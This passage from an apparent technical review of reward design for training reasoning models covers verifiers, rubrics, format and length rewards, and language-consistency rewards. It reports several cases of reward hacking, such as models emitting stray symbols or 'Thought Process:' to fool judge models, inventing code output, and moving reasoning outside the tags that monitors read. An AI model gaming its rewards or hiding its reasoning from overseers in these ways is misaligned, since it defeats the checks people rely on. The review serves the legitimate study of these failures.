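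Mistral also needed partial credit less. In another experiment at the same model size, its starting model already scored 22.7% on LiveCodeBench, so it could earn the full reward on many problems.

### Science and logic

DeepSeek's science questions are all multiple choice, and nearly half are chemistry. This format makes scoring simple but also rewards lucky guesses. If a model can't solve a question with four options and picks at random in all 16 rollouts, it will get at least one right 99% of the time. If four rollouts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives each of those four an advantage of +1.73 and reinforces whatever reasoning came before the answer. On an open question, the same model would score 0 every time and the update would be zero. Over many questions, the credit for lucky guesses should largely cancel out, but it adds noise and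 never favors sound reasoning over guessing.

Mistral therefore turned multiple-choice mathematics problems into open-ended ones, which also made them harder. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did the same with questions about images, if a model judged that the question still made sense without its options and had a single correct answer. In the paper's largest dataset, the share of multiple-choice questions fell from 48.4% to 13.2%. However, open-ended answers bring back the problem of recognizing when two answers are equivalent.

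DeepSeek's logic questions include brain teasers from the web, again as multiple choice, and synthetic puzzles. The synthetic puzzles include ciphers, "zebra" puzzles (working out who lives where from a list of clues) and the 24 game (making 24 from four given numbers). The 24 game needs no reference answer. For 3, 3, 8 and 8, a program can evaluate 8 / (3 − 8/3), get 24, and confirm that the expression uses each number once. Without the second check, "12 × 2" would also pass.

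Models do find such gaps. Helff and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi cover, studied puzzles in which a model has to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the answer produced the right labels. One model learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule, and did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. A stricter checker, which also tested the answer on an equivalent version of the puzzle, almost eliminated the difference between the reward and true performance.

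### Proofs

Mistral, like DeepSeek, left proofs out of its training questions. Every attempt to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational ends with the same conclusion, so checking only the conclusion would reward invalid proofs as well as valid ones. Proofs have to be scored on their steps, which raises the same problems DeepSeek had with grading steps.

Proof assistants such as Lean offer a way around this. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows. A reward of 1 then means that the proof is valid, but the formal statement may not express the intended problem. For example, a translator might accidentally restrict a theorem to natural numbers below zero. No such numbers exist, so the theorem is true regardless of its conclusion, and a worthless proof earns full reward. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi also cover, Ammanamanchi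 and colleagues examined five Lean benchmarks and reported 4,833 findings, including empty statements of this kind and others that were impossible to prove.

Lean can also help with ordinary questions that lack a reference answer. One system in the review used the model's most common answer as the reference, but only if a program could translate it into Lean and prove it. Training this way worked about as well as training with true reference answers. One model averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks with this method and 35.56 with true reference answers. Of the answers that passed, 84.5% were correct. Since Lean's kernel doesn't accept invalid proofs, the errors presumably came from translation.

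A reward for a Lean proof depends only on the formal text, so any English explanations the model writes alongside the proof can be as unclear after training as they were before.

### Choosing and cleaning the problems

Even a perfect verifier is no help if every rollout for a problem gets the same score. Mistral began with 699,000 mathematics problems. It removed incomplete problems, proofs, problems with several parts and others that its rules could not check, which left 501,000. Two passes of filtering by difficulty then cut the set to 38,000, about 5% of the original.

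In the first pass, an older model, Mistral Large 2, attempted each problem 16 times. Mistral removed the problems that this model never solved or solved very often, and trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest. This stronger model then attempted the original set, again 16 times per problem, and Mistral removed the easiest problems and those still unsolved. A single pass with the weaker model would have removed many hard but solvable problems.

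Mistral also dropped problems where most of the stronger model's attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the reference, assuming the reference was probably wrong. This is sensible but can fail, since models also agree on wrong answers. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions. The filter probably removed some good problems that had a tempting wrong answer, but losing a good problem does little harm compared with training on a wrong reference. In another study in the review, Zhu and Kang replaced references with a model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked.

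For code, Mistral ran the available solutions on every test and discarded tests on which too few solutions agreed. If the solutions agreed with one another but not with the expected output, it changed the expected output to theirs. The final set had 35,000 problems, some included twice, once for Python and once for C++.

Problems also become easier for the model as it improves. During training, Mistral added harder problems it had held back and removed those the model now always solved.

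### How verifier errors affect training

A verifier can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept an incorrect one (a false positive). If errors strike at random, their effect has a simple form. Let $\rho^-$ be the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects and $\rho^+$ the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. A correct answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and an incorrect one earns $\rho^+$. GRPO compares rollouts with one another, so what counts is the difference:

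$$J = 1 - \rho^- - \rho^+.$$

On MATH-500, Cai and colleagues found that a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, which gives $J = 0.90$. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones, which gives $J = 0.50$. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues that as long as $J$ is positive, random errors mostly slow training down. If $J$ is zero the model learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative it gets worse. False positives do more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. With $J = 0.3$, a model trained on code reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors.

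Models can tolerate a lot of random error in the rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, which the formula does not predict.

Real verifiers make systematic errors, which a model can learn to exploit. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could build a perfect verifier and then add specific errors. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as without the error. When it accepted answers that were merely close, nearly every rollout was earning a reward by step 50, and the models stopped improving because rewards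 no longer differed within each group of rollouts.

They also made the verifier accept any output that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it but still did most of the arithmetic properly, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, against 85.6% with the perfect verifier. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and invent the result of running it, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. These outcomes depended on how easily the model could find the trick by chance and whether the trick interfered with solving the problem, and the initial error rate did not predict them.

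In one of these experiments, the model learned to answer in Chinese when the verifier rejected correct answers in English. A model that switches languages may therefore be responding to a fault in the accuracy reward, and a developer should rule this out before adding a reward for language.

Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and Qwen models can improve even when the reward is meaningless. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One possible reason is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Clay and colleagues suggest another reason, that random rewards on a narrow set of questions reinforce whatever the model already does most, which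 helps if that is usually right. In either case, a gain on an old benchmark is poor evidence for a verifier unless the researchers also trained a model with random rewards for comparison.

### Language models as verifiers

Language models can recognize equivalent answers that rules miss. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that filtered mathematics traces for correctness before using them in supervised training. It kept 25% of the traces when rules checked the answers and 73% when GPT-4o-mini judged them, though some of the additional traces may have been wrong. DeepSeek also used its DeepSeek-V3 model to judge answers for its second supervised set when rules were not enough. The judge's mistakes there were limited to a fixed set of examples, but in reinforcement learning the model being trained can keep searching for outputs that fool the judge.

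A common compromise is to apply rules first and consult a language model only about answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues used a small, general-purpose model for the second check. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took about a quarter longer. *TinyV* (2025) does the same with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for the purpose. According to Gupta and Joshi, it gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and each step took 6% longer, but the study did not report how often the small model accepted wrong answers.

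That omission matters because Huang and colleagues' second checker was fooled during training, even after fine-tuning had made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. After about 450 training steps, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same outputs fell steeply. The model had learned to output a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the checker accepted. Applying rules first didn't help, because the rules rejected these outputs and sent them on to the same checker.

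Larger judges make similar mistakes. Zhao and colleagues, also in the review, found that single symbols and stock openings fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. When they trained a model against a susceptible judge, 94% of its outputs were only the words "Thought Process:". The judge was rewarding the appearance of reasoning, which is a particular danger when a model's opinion is used to reward readable traces.

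Some verifiers are harder to fool. Huang and colleagues also trained with xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They recommend using rules where rules catch most correct answers, and elsewhere combining rules with a verifier, preferably one of this type. That seems right for mathematics, though the evidence for xVerify's resistance comes from one training run. Fine-tuning a judge on known tricks also helps, but in one experiment in the review, a further search found new tricks that worked 9 to 31% of the time.

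### Rubrics

Many questions have no single correct answer to compare with. A rubric breaks the judgment into a list of criteria, and a language model decides whether a response meets each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

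$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

A question about chest pain might have four scoring criteria: the response urges emergency care (essential, weight 1.0), names the likely causes (important, 0.7), uses plain words (optional, 0.3) and avoids unsafe advice about drugs (a pitfall, 0.9). A response that meets all but the first earns 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66, even though it omits what the patient most needs to know.

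Gunjal and colleagues got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating. This gave relative improvements over a rating without a rubric of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. HealthBench itself uses rubrics for scoring, so the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is probably the fairer measure. In a further test on HealthBench, much of the benefit came from reference answers. Scores were 23.9% with a plain rating, 31.7% with a rating that used a reference answer, 32.0% with rubrics written without reference answers and 35.9% with rubrics written with them. Rubrics written by physicians gave 34.8%, no better than the best synthetic ones.

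Yu and colleagues address the chest-pain problem by setting the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion. They also use the language model as little as possible. If a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time or a number, the model only extracts the value from the response, without seeing the reference, and a program compares the two. On 15 benchmarks of questions about images, their method beat ordinary answer checking by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data.

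A better judge can't make up for a bad rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that when a model was trained on medical questions with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that its responses did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65%. This share did not rise with a strong judge, but other models comparing responses without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of questions. The trained model was presumably meeting the rubric's criteria at the expense of whatever the rubric left out.

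### Preference models

DeepSeek used learned reward models for the general requests in its final stage, such as writing and role-play. To train one for helpfulness, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times, with the responses in random order to cancel any bias toward the first. It kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, and made sure that winners and losers were of similar length overall so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long responses.

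Even with these precautions, the reward model was open to reward hacking. As training continued, its scores kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek attributes this to biases in the reward model, which let the trained model score well with responses people would not prefer. The company shows the effect in a single graph with no comparison run, so it is hard to distinguish exploitation of the reward model from ordinary forgetting of programming skills. In either case, developers cannot rely on the training reward as their only measure of progress. DeepSeek responded by using preference rewards only at the end of training.

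## Rewarding tags, answer boxes and length

A verifier can only score an answer that it can find. Developers therefore tell the model where to write its reasoning and where to put its answer, and many of them add a format reward for complying. The check is usually simple pattern matching. In *Magistral*, an output passes if it meets these conditions:

- It starts with the tag that opens the trace and contains the matching closing tag, with exactly one such pair in the whole output.
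- In mathematics, the text after the trace has the final answer in a box.
- In coding, the text after the trace has at least one code block labelled with its programming language.

The box and the code block mark the answer for the verifier, which might otherwise extract the wrong number from a paragraph containing several. The tags let developers treat the trace and the answer differently. For instance, DeepSeek applied its helpfulness reward only to the text after the trace, to interfere less with the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* also cites interpretability as a reason for the tags, because they mark the reasoning for later analysis.

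### Adding the format reward or using it as a gate

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward was the sum of an equally weighted accuracy reward and format reward. Mistral instead checked format first. An output that broke any formatting rule got 0, and the verifier didn't check its answer. An output that followed all the rules got 0.1, plus another 0.9 if its answer was correct.

Suppose a model answers one question four times, twice correctly and twice incorrectly. One correct output and one incorrect output lack the tag that closes the trace. All four have the answer in a box, so DeepSeek's verifier could still find it. In the table, each of DeepSeek's two rewards is worth 1, and the sign of the advantage is set by each output's total reward minus the mean of the four, which is also shown.

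| Output | R1-Zero reward | Distance from mean | Magistral reward | Distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, correct format | 2 | +1 | 1.0 | +0.725 |
| Right answer, missing tag | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.275 |
| Wrong answer, correct format | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.175 |
| Wrong answer, missing tag | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.275 |

Both designs favor the right answer in the correct format. DeepSeek's design gives the same reward to a right answer with a missing tag and a wrong answer with perfect tags, and in this group neither affects the update. Under Mistral's gate, the right answer with a missing tag gets no reward, and training pushes the model away from it slightly harder than from the well-formatted wrong answer.

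Mistral's gate makes sense if the model rarely breaks the required format. Magistral Medium started from an instruction-tuned model, which presumably followed the format most of the time, so the gate would have denied reward to few correct solutions. Formatting alone also earns less in Mistral's design, where a wrong answer with perfect tags gets a tenth of the maximum reward, compared with half in DeepSeek's.

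Adding the two rewards can also make training look more successful than it is if a developer plots only the total. A base model might solve 15% of its questions and never use the tags. If it then learns only to use the tags, its average reward under DeepSeek's design rises from 0.15 to 1.15, although it solves no more questions. This is a real risk because format is much easier to learn than mathematics, and the model can earn the format reward even on questions it can't solve.

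### Strict rules and weak models

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on open base models, compared two rewards. One depended only on whether the answer was correct, while the other also gave −1 to any output that broke the required format. With the format penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's outputs quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but its training suffered later.

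The explanation in *SimpleRL-Zoo* is that many base models can't follow the format well at first, so the penalty falls on many otherwise correct attempts. If the only right answer in a group lacks its box, it scores −1 while the boxed wrong answers score 0, and the update favors the wrong answers. This explanation fits Llama better than Qwen, which had little trouble with the format from the start.

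*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used no separate format reward. A program compared the text between the answer tags with the reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An answer outside the tags earned nothing, so the accuracy reward also encouraged correct formatting. Unlike in DeepSeek's design, a wrong answer never earned credit for its layout. Even before this training, the base model usually produced well-formatted outputs when given a suitable prompt, and it soon learned the layout from the accuracy reward alone. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found more complicated rewards unnecessary, and they thought such rewards might invite reward hacking.

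A clear prompt and a verifier that allows small formatting errors therefore seem safer for a base model. A developer can tighten the rules once most outputs comply.

### What the tags do not guarantee

A format reward does not depend on the text between the tags, so even DeepSeek-R1-Zero's hard-to-read traces could earn it. Mistral prompted its model to write a rough draft inside the tags, "as casual and as long as you want", and then a concise summary after them. Mistral found that this wording made the model's outputs more varied, which helped the model explore different solutions.

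The tags don't guarantee any reasoning, either. Mistral's rules, as listed above, would accept an opening tag followed immediately by a closing one. The forecasting model trained by Mule and colleagues kept earning its format reward in much this way after it stopped reasoning.

If an output has two closing tags, one program may separate the trace from the answer at the first tag and another at the second. Mistral's rule of exactly one pair of tags prevents this.

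### Reasoning outside the tags

Hybrid reasoning models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and skipping the trace is faster and cheaper. In Qwen3, a family of hybrid models, the software turns reasoning off by inserting an empty pair of tags before the model starts to write. But when developers train hybrid models with reinforcement learning, the reasoning tends to reappear in the answer.

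Some rewards directly encourage models to move their reasoning from the trace into the answer. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn to decide when a trace is worthwhile. The usual method gives a correct answer a higher reward if it comes without a trace, and a program judges from the first token whether there is one. A model can therefore close the trace immediately, reason at length in the answer, and still receive the higher reward. At an early stage of training one such model, AutoThink, the outputs classified as having no trace averaged 10,845 tokens on AIME 2024, compared with 11,976 for those with one.

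Their remedy is to cap the length of answers without a reasoning trace, with a separate cap for each question. The cap is twice the average length of the solutions the model writes after a trace, since these give an idea of how long an answer without reasoning should be. If they average 400 tokens, an answer without a trace can use 800. Within the cap, it earns 2 if correct and −1 if wrong, and beyond the cap it earns −2 in either case. An answer with a trace earns 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. An earlier method used one cap for all questions, which works less well because the full reasoning for an easy question can be shorter than the bare solution to a hard one. Gan and colleagues' method roughly halved the number of tokens and improved accuracy. They found hidden reasoning in fewer than 10% of the outputs that supposedly had none.

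Reasoning can also leak into the answer when there is no bonus for leaving out the trace. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three Qwen3 models with reasoning turned off. On 90 AIME problems, the accuracy of the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 17% to 43%. Its average output grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and words and phrases such as "wait" increased from 1.3 to 13 per output. With reasoning turned on, the original model already scored 74%. Zhu and colleagues argue that training had largely reactivated this existing ability and taught the model little new.

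Two of their experiments on the 8-billion-parameter model support this. In one, they exaggerated the effect of training by multiplying the change in the model's weights. With the change tripled, 51% of outputs contained a tag closing a trace that the model had never opened. The original model never did this in 1,260 outputs. Across the exaggerated versions, the stray tag typically came 91% of the way through the output, almost exactly where the closing tag comes in an ordinary output with a trace. Accuracy reached 72% but never exceeded the original model's 74%. In the other, they took the part of the trained model's internal activations that best separates the two modes and replaced it with the original model's values. This removed 75% of the improvement.

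Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, found a similar effect across three models and three training methods, including supervised fine-tuning. They measured how far training had moved each model's activations toward its reasoning mode, then reversed the movement. In nine checkpoints that had improved, 42% to 79% of the improvement depended on this movement. Two other checkpoints had become less accurate and had moved away from the reasoning mode, and reversing that movement made them more accurate. The procedure therefore probably does not lower accuracy simply by damaging the model. The percentages are rough, since they depend on a single direction in one layer of each model.

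Leaked reasoning is mainly a nuisance for users, who wanted a short answer and have to read the model's rough working. It is also a problem for any monitoring program that reads only the text between the tags, because the tags are empty. A simple format check would not detect the leak, since the tags themselves are correctly formatted.

### Penalizing words such as "wait"

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, had the same problem with Mellum 2, a coding model with one version that reasons first and another that answers directly. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early reinforcement learning run led the direct version to reason in its answers, with sentences such as "Wait, let me check online or think again."

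JetBrains responded by penalizing words and phrases that tend to accompany such reasoning, including "wait", "actually" and "hmm". The penalty reduces the reward for a correct answer in three tiers, depending on how many of these words it contains. JetBrains used it only on tasks where the output had no legitimate need for the words, and did not apply it to the reasoning version's traces.

Near the end of training, the average mathematics output contained 7.3 of these words without the penalty and 0.6 with it. Part of the drop reflects shorter outputs. The rate per 1,000 characters fell less steeply, from 0.75 to 0.21, which implies that the average output shrank from about 9,700 characters to about 2,900. Such a large reduction in length suggests that the model was reasoning less in its answers, not just switching to phrases that weren't on the list. The model still improved with the penalty,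 and its score on the 2025 and 2026 AIME exams rose from 29.9% to 41.7% during reinforcement learning.

Penalizing words such as "wait" in a reasoning trace is risky because they often mark where a model corrects a mistake. A model that lost reward for using them might stop checking its work, or it might keep checking without showing it. An overseer would find it hard to tell which had happened.

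### Length penalties

Many developers also penalize the length of the whole output. Mistral's penalty begins shortly before the maximum length. For an output of $n$ tokens, with a maximum of $L$ and a penalty zone of $B$ tokens below it, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0, & n \le L-B \\ -0.1 \cdot \dfrac{n-(L-B)}{B}, & L-B < n \le L \\ -0.1, & n > L. \end{cases}$$

With a maximum of 40,000 tokens and a penalty zone of 8,000, an output of up to 32,000 tokens is not penalized. An output of 36,000 tokens is halfway through the zone and has 0.05 deducted from its reward. The penalty never exceeds 0.1, so a correct answer close to the limit still earns about 0.9, far more than a short wrong one.

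This penalty is meant to keep outputs from running into the cutoff. Mistral did not want short traces, so it raised the penalty-free length during training from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then to 32,000 to let them keep growing. In an analysis of its smaller model, Mistral found that average reward rose with the logarithm of output length, so each doubling of length gave roughly the same gain. Kojic and colleagues describe a similar penalty for Mellum 2, but JetBrains excluded outputs over the limit from training so that the model would not learn from attempts that had merely been cut off.

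By contrast, a penalty on every token can raise a model's reward while lowering its accuracy. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 for each token. After 50 steps, the model's average output on GSM8K had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. On these figures, its average reward rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because the reduction in the token penalty outweighed the loss of a third of the correct answers. A smaller deduction per token might have avoided this, but the experiment tested only one value, on one small model whose outputs were already short.

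### Adjusting the penalty to difficulty

Hard questions usually need longer traces, so a fixed length penalty falls mostly on them. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes several alternatives. Some penalize long outputs less, and others change the penalty with the model's current accuracy. Another approach is to state a target length in the prompt and reward the model for meeting it.

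Pardinas and colleagues compared a fixed length penalty with one adjusted for difficulty when they trained Apriel-Reasoner. The fixed penalty starts 2,000 tokens before the 16,000-token limit and rises to 1, ten times Mistral's maximum, so a correct answer of 15,000 tokens loses half its reward. The adjusted version multiplies the penalty on a correct answer by the share of rollouts in its group that are correct. If only two of eight rollouts solve the question, the same answer loses 0.125 instead of 0.5. Wrong answers and outputs cut off at the limit still receive the full penalty. The adjustment requires no extra rollouts, because training already samples a group for each question.

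The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of output tokens in parentheses. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | LiveCodeBench (v5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 73.3 (16,600) | 68.8 (10,500) | 76.4 (3,500) | 61.4 (14,900) |
| Fixed penalty | 71.7 (11,100) | 68.9 (4,500) | 75.6 (1,500) | 67.7 (7,000) |
| Adjusted penalty | 78.3 (11,300) | 69.8 (5,800) | 77.3 (1,900) | 70.8 (7,400) |

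The two trained models differ only in the penalty, so this is a fair comparison. The model trained with the adjusted penalty was more accurate on all four tests. It used slightly more tokens on AIME and LiveCodeBench, and about 28% more on the other two. With the fixed penalty, accuracy on AIME and MMLU-Pro was slightly below the base model's. The largest accuracy difference between the trained models, 6.6 points on AIME, amounts to two questions out of 30, and Apriel-Reasoner's score on this test had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across runs.

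The extra tokens went mainly to hard questions, as intended. On the six AIME questions that the fixed-penalty model solved less than a quarter of the time, the adjusted penalty raised accuracy from 10% to 22%, and correct outputs grew from 21,766 tokens to 23,259. On the 19 easiest questions, correct outputs were 6% shorter and accuracy fell from 96% to 94%. This breakdown probably exaggerates the contrast a little. Pardinas and colleagues sorted the questions by the fixed-penalty model's results, so its worst questions will include some on which it did badly by chance.

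This adjustment depends on answers being clearly right or wrong. In writing or giving advice, responses often differ only slightly in quality, and a reward for brevity can easily outweigh the difference. Suppose three responses have quality scores of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.60. The mean is 0.66, so training favors the first two. If the third earns a bonus of 0.12 for being short, its total becomes 0.72 and the mean rises to 0.70. Training now favors only the worst response, and it pushes the model away from the second, whose reward hasn't changed.

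Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often such reversals happen by applying an existing length-control method to a stored set of outputs. The sign of the advantage changed in 11.73% of cases with graded quality scores, but in 0.30% when they converted the same scores to pass or fail. Their own method calculates advantages from quality alone, then gives a bonus only to shorter responses that already have a positive advantage. Its outputs were about 32% shorter than those from training without length control, and it kept 98 to 102% of the gain in quality. Two earlier methods kept 68 to 76% at similar lengths.

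### Whether shorter traces are easier to read

A trace can be shorter because it leaves out repetition, which should help a reader, or because it leaves out explanations needed to follow it. The traces in *ORION*'s compact notation were very short, but most readers would presumably have to learn the notation to understand them.

The most direct evidence comes from Pardinas and colleagues, who used GPT-5.4 to divide traces on AIME 2025 into steps and classify each one. Apriel-Reasoner wrote about as many steps as its base model but used about 35% fewer tokens per step in correct responses. Steps that only repeated earlier results or added filler fell from 21.4% to 14.2% of the total, while steps that checked a result rose from 5.3% to 8.1%. The researchers conclude that the reasoning became more concise without becoming shallower.

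That seems a reasonable reading, but it doesn't establish that the traces were easier to follow. Fewer repeated steps should make reading easier, but shorter steps may not, because a step can shrink by losing filler or by losing the words that explain why it follows from the previous one. A token count doesn't distinguish between the two. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the length penalty, since the base model had not been through any reinforcement learning.

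*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) treats brevity and usefulness to a reader as separate parts of legibility. It measures brevity by length, repetition and backtracking, on the grounds that abandoned approaches interrupt the argument. Apriel-Reasoner's traces were shorter and less repetitive than the base model's, but a slightly larger share of their steps were backtracking (6.4%, up from 5.6%). The paper measures usefulness by how well a weaker model can continue from a partial trace. This would be a better test of a length penalty, because if the weaker model did worse with the shortened traces than with the originals, the penalty would probably have removed something a reader needs.

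## Rewarding a trace that stays in one language

Rewards for accuracy, format and length do not require the trace to be in a particular language, so training can produce traces that depart from the language of the question or mix in words from other languages. Some developers therefore measure the language of the trace and include that measurement in the reward.

### Why languages mix

A base model trained on both English and Chinese can write most steps of an argument in either language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that language mixing was especially common when the training questions were in several languages. In preliminary experiments without a language reward, Mistral often got outputs that combined English, Chinese and Russian words. The outputs were coherent, but Mistral thought users would not want them.

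An accuracy reward does not depend on language, but training can still favor English if the model solves more problems when it reasons in English. Suppose a model attempts a Thai question eight times, reasoning in English four times and in Thai four times. Three of the English attempts and one of the Thai attempts are correct. Half the group is correct, so GRPO gives each correct attempt an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one −1. The advantages add up to +2 for the English attempts and −2 for the Thai attempts, so on balance the update makes English reasoning more likely.

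This effect can be very strong. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on examples that included traces in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. They tested it on MMATH, a set of 374 mathematics problems translated into ten languages. Before reinforcement learning, 59% to 97% of the model's reasoning steps were in the language of the question, depending on the language. Afterward, the share was about 3% for French and lower for the other four. Accuracy rose in all five languages, as one would expect if the model had moved to the language in which it reasons best.

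*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) reports a similar shift in an artificial setting. The researchers fine-tuned a model so that its behavior, such as answering or refusing, depended on the language of its trace and the type of question. They then applied GRPO to only one type of question. The traces moved toward Chinese on both types, although the reward never depended on language.

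Foreign words can also appear one at a time. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a trillion-parameter reasoning model, says that foreign words appeared in traces as the developers allowed longer outputs. Some were isolated words to which the model assigned low probability, and a longer trace has more places for one to occur. Microsoft AI was mainly worried about the stability of training. One program generates the rollouts and another updates the model, and the two should assign the same probabilities to the same text. Mixed-language traces coincided with sudden gaps between the two programs' probabilities, and these gaps eventually destabilized training.

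### Three ways to score consistency

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of target-language words}}{\text{number of words}}$$

It ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores the answer. DeepSeek adds it directly to the other rewards.

Mistral adds 0.1 to the reward if the question, the trace and the answer are all in the same language. To check this, it strips mathematical typesetting and code blocks from each, then runs a fastText classifier, a small program that picks the most likely language of a text.

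Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, use a penalty instead. They trained M-Thinker, a pair of models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to reason in the language of the question. Let $D(x)$ be the set of languages that a program called langdetect finds in a text $x$, and let $\ell$ be the language of the question. Then

$$R_{\text{lc}} = \begin{cases} 0, & D(\text{trace}) = D(\text{answer}) = \{\ell\} \\ -1, & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

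An output that receives −1 here also receives −1 overall, even if its answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues chose this strict rule because they thought a small bonus like Mistral's would constrain the language only weakly.

To compare the three, take an English question about the average speed of a train that covers 120 km in 1.5 hours. The model writes this trace and then gives the correct answer in English:

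> The train covers 120 km in 1.5 hours, 所以 speed = 120/1.5 = 80. Check: 80 × 1.5 = 120, 正确.

The two Chinese words mean "so" and "correct". Leaving out numbers and symbols, the trace has eight English words and two Chinese ones.

| Reward | Possible values | This trace | Same trace in English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Magistral | 0 or 0.1 | 0.1, if the classifier picks English | 0.1 |
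| M-Thinker | −1 or 0 | −1, if the detector notices the Chinese | 0 |

The three rewards differ most on traces like this one, with a few foreign words. A trace entirely in Chinese would get the lowest score from each. DeepSeek's reward falls with every foreign word, but by less in longer traces. Two Chinese words lower it by 0.2 here and by only 0.0004 in a trace of 5,000 words. Mistral's reward doesn't change until there is enough Chinese to change the classifier's result. M-Thinker's rule allows no mixing, but it can only penalize mixing that the detector catches.

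### Formulas, code, names and loanwords

The score of 0.8 depends on how words are counted. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple program might count each character as a word. The trace would then have four Chinese words and score 8/12, or 0.67. A program that splits the text at spaces finds 21 items, including numbers and symbols. If only English words count toward the score, it is 8/21, or 0.38. If numbers and symbols count too, it is 19/21, or 0.90.

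Under the strictest of these counts, formulas lower the score, so even the all-English version of the trace would get 10/21, or 0.48. A model could raise its reward by writing "multiplied by" instead of "×", which would make most mathematics harder to read.

Code causes a similar problem, since a Chinese trace about a Python program has to contain English words such as "for" and "print". Removing code blocks, as Mistral does, helps with complete programs but not with a variable name in the middle of a sentence. Names and loanwords are harder to handle with a rule, because "Paris" is spelled the same in English and French, and "software" is also an Italian word.

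A reward can check the script of a text without identifying its words. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a model built mainly for Arabic and uses a penalty that grows with the share of letters in the wrong script, such as Latin letters in an Arabic answer. The developers waive the penalty for code and structured output. Checking the script distinguishes Arabic from English well, but it would count "DNA" against an Arabic answer, and it can't distinguish French from English.

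Japanese poses another problem because it shares many characters with Chinese. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) measures how often a model reasons in Japanese by checking for hiragana, phonetic characters that Chinese does not use. A trace counts as Japanese if it contains even one hiragana character, so an English trace that quoted one word in hiragana would pass. The paper's example outputs are entirely in Japanese, but the measure alone could not have shown that.

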